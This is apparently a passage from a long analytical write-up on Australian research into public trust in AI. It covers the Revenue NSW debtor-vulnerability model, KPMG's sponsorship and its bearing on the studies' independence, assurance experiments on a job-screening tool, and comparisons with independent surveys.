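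CommBank (2026) announced a newer survey, the AI Attitudes Barometer, which is separate from the global series. The Australian bank and Melbourne Business School conducted this study of attitudes to AI in banking with guidance from Gillespie. They surveyed 5,109 Australians in August and September 2025, and 45% agreed that banks using AI give customers better outcomes than banks that do not. The bank calls the project longitudinal. If the same people are surveyed again, it could show who changes their mind, which the 17-country comparison cannot.

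### Debt collection in New South Wales

Lockey continued to work with Curtis and Pool outside the surveys. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) examines a system at Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. Lockey is the fourth of six authors, all of whom had worked on the 2023 conference paper about AI in a community safety service. The case study is the kind of research he and Gillespie called for in their 2021 review.

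Revenue NSW can issue orders to take unpaid debts straight from a person's bank account. After it automated these orders, their number rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, though only 2% succeeded. The software took no account of whether debtors were in hardship, and complaints surged. The state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, found that full automation was unlawful because the law required human discretion.

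In 2018 the department introduced a machine-learning model to find people who should be spared. It compares each debtor with people already known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, type of offence and amount owed. When it flags someone, the automatic order stops and a case worker contacts them. They may be able to settle the debt through a drug rehabilitation or education programme instead of paying.

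The researchers interviewed developers, managers, the responsible minister and outside regulators, and checked their accounts against parliamentary transcripts, media articles and official reports. They identified six practices that helped the department to show that its use of AI was trustworthy:

- choosing a purpose that benefits the people affected
- being frank about the system's limitations
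- involving experts from different fields
- testing and monitoring the model
- leaving consequential decisions to humans
- keeping the system in line with the law and the bodies that oversee it

Being frank included meeting regularly with the Ombudsman, legal aid lawyers and union delegates and asking them what officials had overlooked. Staff who feared for their jobs had fortnightly sessions where managers could admit they did not yet know an answer.

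Smith and colleagues contrast this with Robodebt, an unlawful federal system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients, some of them wrong. An error by Robodebt could leave someone facing a false debt, whereas if the Revenue NSW model wrongly flags a person as vulnerable, the worst result is that someone who could have paid escapes an automatic order. They also say that missing a vulnerable person does no harm. That is too generous, since such a person loses the protection the model was meant to provide, even if they are no worse off than before it existed.

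The main evidence of public trust is an 87% fall in complaints that warranted action, from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20. The Ombudsman credited the model. But the department had also started leaving a minimum balance in debtors' accounts in 2016 and added human oversight of the orders in 2019, and either change could have prevented complaints. Privacy rules kept the researchers from identifying and interviewing debtors, so they relied on people who speak for debtors. They also chose the case because it had gone well. They report seeing the six practices in other public-sector projects, but a stronger test would be whether agencies that followed the practices rarely lost public trust.

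Lockey is also associate advisor on a doctorate at the University of Queensland, alongside Michael Noetel. The thesis, "Red Lines: Intolerable AI Thresholds Informed by the Global Public and AI Experts", concerns what AI should never be allowed to do, whereas the surveys asked whether AI should be regulated and by whom.

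## The partnership with KPMG and the independence of the research

KPMG, which audits and advises companies, began supporting Gillespie's research before she and Lockey ran their first survey on AI. Campus Morning Mail's *Cogin gets the engagement wheels turning at UoQ* reported that KPMG would fund a three-year chair in organisational trust, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral researchers. The item is undated but probably from 2018, because it refers back about a year to a story from October 2017, and KPMG's grant number begins with 2018. According to UQ Business School's *Trust issues* (2021), the two sides formalised the partnership in 2019.

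AI was not the original reason for the chair, though the partnership included work on it from the start. When UQ Business School announced the chair, the dean referred to breaches of trust that recent royal commissions, a type of Australian public inquiry, had exposed. KPMG Australia's chairman, Alison Kitchen, said she could recall few meetings in her first year in which trust hadn't come up. KPMG was backing a field in which Gillespie, the first holder of the chair, was already established. She was to turn research on trust into guidelines for companies. As part of the partnership, she also launched a project on trust in the digital age, covering AI and other technologies such as blockchain.

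Gillespie continued to work with KPMG after she moved. The University of Melbourne announced that she would lead a research programme with KPMG Australia, and the 2025 study acknowledges support from a "Chair in Trust research partnership" between the university and KPMG Australia. Melbourne Business School says that she and her collaborators have won over $12 million in government and industry funding, but does not give KPMG's share.

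The source of Lockey's salary is less clear. He arrived in Queensland as a postdoctoral fellow in Gillespie's group in August 2019, soon after KPMG had agreed to fund a postdoctoral post there. He may well have filled that post, but the evidence is circumstantial because Campus Morning Mail did not name the researcher. The evidence that KPMG paid him at Melbourne is even weaker, since the acknowledgement in the 2025 study concerns the research and not his salary.

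### Who did what

The surveys' funding changed between the third and the fourth. For the third, which covered 17 countries, Lockey and colleagues had the KPMG chair grant and an Australian government grant awarded to the university's AI Collaboratory. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the fourth, which covered 47 countries.

Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the 2025 research independently, though it sought comments at various stages from an advisory board of academics and industry experts. The report names 18 people in its advisory group without giving their employers. At least four have worked for KPMG:

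- James Mabbott was the partner in charge of KPMG Futures.
- David Rowlands was KPMG International's global head of AI.
- Rita Fentener van Vlissingen was a KPMG author of a joint report in 2020.
- Jessica Wyndham became KPMG's Trusted AI Lead in 2024, the year the survey began. According to KPMG's *Jessica Wyndham*, she develops responsible approaches to the AI products and services that the firm designs and uses.

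Two other members of the group, Kathryn Wright and Melany Eli, were also among the seven people credited with producing the report.

The research can still be independent under this arrangement. Researchers can listen to a sponsor's advice and reject it, and people who use AI in business may spot a badly worded question. But readers cannot tell which comments came from KPMG, or whether any of them changed the questionnaire or the conclusions. Publishing the advisers' comments with the researchers' replies would help, and listing each adviser's employer would be easier.

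The 2023 report raises a different problem, because one of its five authors had helped to build a KPMG product. The university said its own team led the study, and Lockey and colleagues list four Queensland researchers as authors. The fifth author, Ali Akbari, was one of three KPMG authors of a 2020 report. According to Gradient Institute's profile, *Ali Akbari*, he led development of KPMG's Trustworthy AI Model in research with the University of Queensland. He has also worked for Unisys and the Commonwealth Bank and is now the institute's director of AI practice. The profile gives no dates, so he may have left KPMG before the 2023 report came out. He was not an author of the 2025 report but is thanked in it for feedback.

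*Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020), which set out a model for organisations, was written jointly by two authors from the university and three from KPMG. Lockey was not among them. By October 2021 Gillespie's team was also working with KPMG on practical toolkits, and she told UQ Business School that they were developing "maturity indexes" to help organisations find their strengths and weaknesses in building trust. By then the researchers were measuring public demand for trustworthy AI while helping a consultancy develop tools to meet it. This tied them to KPMG more closely than a grant would, although the sources do not connect Lockey with the toolkits.

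### KPMG's interest in the results

KPMG sells services to companies that worry about trust in AI. In Melbourne Business School's press release for the 2025 study, Rowlands, a member of the study's advisory group, said that people want assurance over the AI systems they use. He then promoted KPMG's "Trusted AI approach", which he said was meant "to make trust not only tangible but measurable for clients".

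Alongside the study, KPMG published a separate document for business leaders that recommended four priorities, including enhancing trust and strengthening governance. The firm had already issued a guide for the same audience, *Trusted AI governance* (2024), and it cited its work with Queensland in a policy submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. When the 17-country results came out, Mabbott told iTnews, in *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, that many Australians wanted an independent AI regulator. iTnews attributed the call for better regulation to KPMG alone in its headline.

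A finding can be true even when a sponsor has an interest in it, and the 2025 report gives readers a good deal of information for checking its findings. Gillespie and colleagues published the wording of many questions, the answers they counted as agreement, and the sample sizes and results for each country. The report is also free to copy and adapt for non-commercial purposes.

Many of its findings are awkward for business. Some employees admitted to breaking company policy on AI, including by uploading sensitive information to public tools. In advanced economies, 40% of people had low confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest, and only 20% thought there was too much regulation.

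Findings like these are more embarrassing for KPMG's clients than for KPMG. A company whose staff paste customer records into a chatbot may pay for advice on policies and training, and new laws create work for firms that help companies comply. Evidence that the public does not care about assurance, or that assurance does not work, would hurt KPMG. The 2025 study contains a little evidence of public indifference, since independent checks, the mechanism closest to auditing, were the least popular, though most respondents still favoured them.

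The sponsor's influence may be easier to see in the questions than in the percentages. In 2021 Mabbott called trust "the flywheel around which adoption and uptake will accelerate". The 2025 report likewise describes its four pathways as routes to "trusted and sustained AI adoption", and its executive summary calls the benefits of AI "undeniable". Lockey and Gillespie's literature review had a more neutral aim, which was for people to trust a system only as much as its trustworthiness warrants. A study built around that aim would have given as much space to when people should withhold trust as to how to increase it. The 2025 report does warn about employees who rely on AI without checking it, but it mostly presents low trust as a challenge to overcome, which suits a firm whose clients want to introduce AI.

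The university has an interest too. Respondents had more confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations than in companies or governments, and Gillespie and colleagues concluded that companies and governments had an opportunity to develop AI with universities. Confidence in universities is not evidence that such collaborations would produce better AI.

### The job-screening experiments

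The surveys asked people whether assurance would make them more willing to trust AI. *Necessary but not Sufficient* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2022) tested whether assurance had this effect, using two experiments on an AI tool that screens job applicants.

In the first experiment, with 267 participants, those who learned that an ethical review board governed the tool trusted and accepted it more than those who received no information about a review. The second, with 653 participants, broadly repeated this result and also tested human oversight of the tool's output. Ethical review combined with human oversight raised trust and acceptance, but human oversight alone did not. Even with assurance, average trust and acceptance remained low.

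These results seem to conflict with the survey answers. In the 2025 survey, human oversight was ten points more popular than third-party checks. In the experiment, human oversight made no difference by itself, while the review board did. The comparison is rough, because a review board is not the same as an outside auditor and job applicants are judging something that could keep them from getting a job. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people can predict what will change their minds. The qualitative part of the research also indicated that human oversight was important to people. Perhaps participants already assumed that a person would check the tool, so hearing about it told them nothing new.

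The low scores support the title's claim that assurance is "not sufficient" for trust, but the experiment cannot establish that it is "necessary". Finding that assurance raises average trust does not show that people do not trust such a tool without it. Lockey and colleagues called the evidence preliminary.

The paper counts in favour of the researchers' independence because they published it during the KPMG partnership and it limits what a seller of assurance can promise. But a careless seller could exploit one of its results. Participants responded to information about a review board, and they could have done so even if the board had not made the tool any fairer. In the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues advise organisations to invest in mechanisms that "signal trustworthy use", which is sound advice only if the signal is accurate.

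### Surveys from outside the partnership

In the 2025 study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 46% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) gives the same figure. According to Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (2026), that survey ran from 20 to 28 January 2026, about a year after the other ended. The match suggests that KPMG's involvement did not distort the Australian results on this question.

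The campaign has its own interest because it wants stronger guardrails. Its summary states that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, although the figure is 46%. The Melbourne press release had overstated distrust in a similar way. In both cases the published figures are more reliable than the summary.

Michael Noetel, a Queensland psychologist who advises a doctoral student with Lockey, led a survey of 933 Australians about the risks of AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Respondents had to choose between the two. When Gillespie and colleagues asked whether there was already too much regulation, people could stay neutral or say they did not know, and 35% of those in advanced economies did so. Of the rest, about 69% disagreed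 that there was too much. The questions and populations differ, but the balance of opinion is similar when the undecided are excluded.

Only 23% of Noetel's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, whereas in the 2025 study between 46% and 60% of Australians had confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. Much of the gap probably arises because ensuring safety is a more demanding test and because Gillespie and colleagues included people with only "moderate" confidence. Across the advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in these companies but only 30% had high confidence. The team's counting rules do not consistently favour business, since including moderate confidence makes the companies look better but grouping neutral answers with unwillingness to trust makes AI look worse.

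Both surveys found strong support for safeguards. Nine in ten of Noetel's respondents said that measures such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust, and 83% of respondents worldwide said the same of assurance mechanisms in the 2025 study. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*, reported that 70% of the more than 2,300 Australians surveyed by the Tech Policy Design Institute said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. The demand for safeguards is therefore not limited to surveys that KPMG supported. But all three results rely on people's predictions of their own behaviour, and the job-screening experiments give reason not to take those predictions literally.

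Noetel's survey also included a trade-off, which the questions on assurance did not. Eighty percent said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The scenario was hypothetical, with the odds given, so the result does not show what Australians would accept if a real delay required them to give something up. But it does suggest that many would put safety ahead of speed, a preference that a survey focused on adoption could easily miss.
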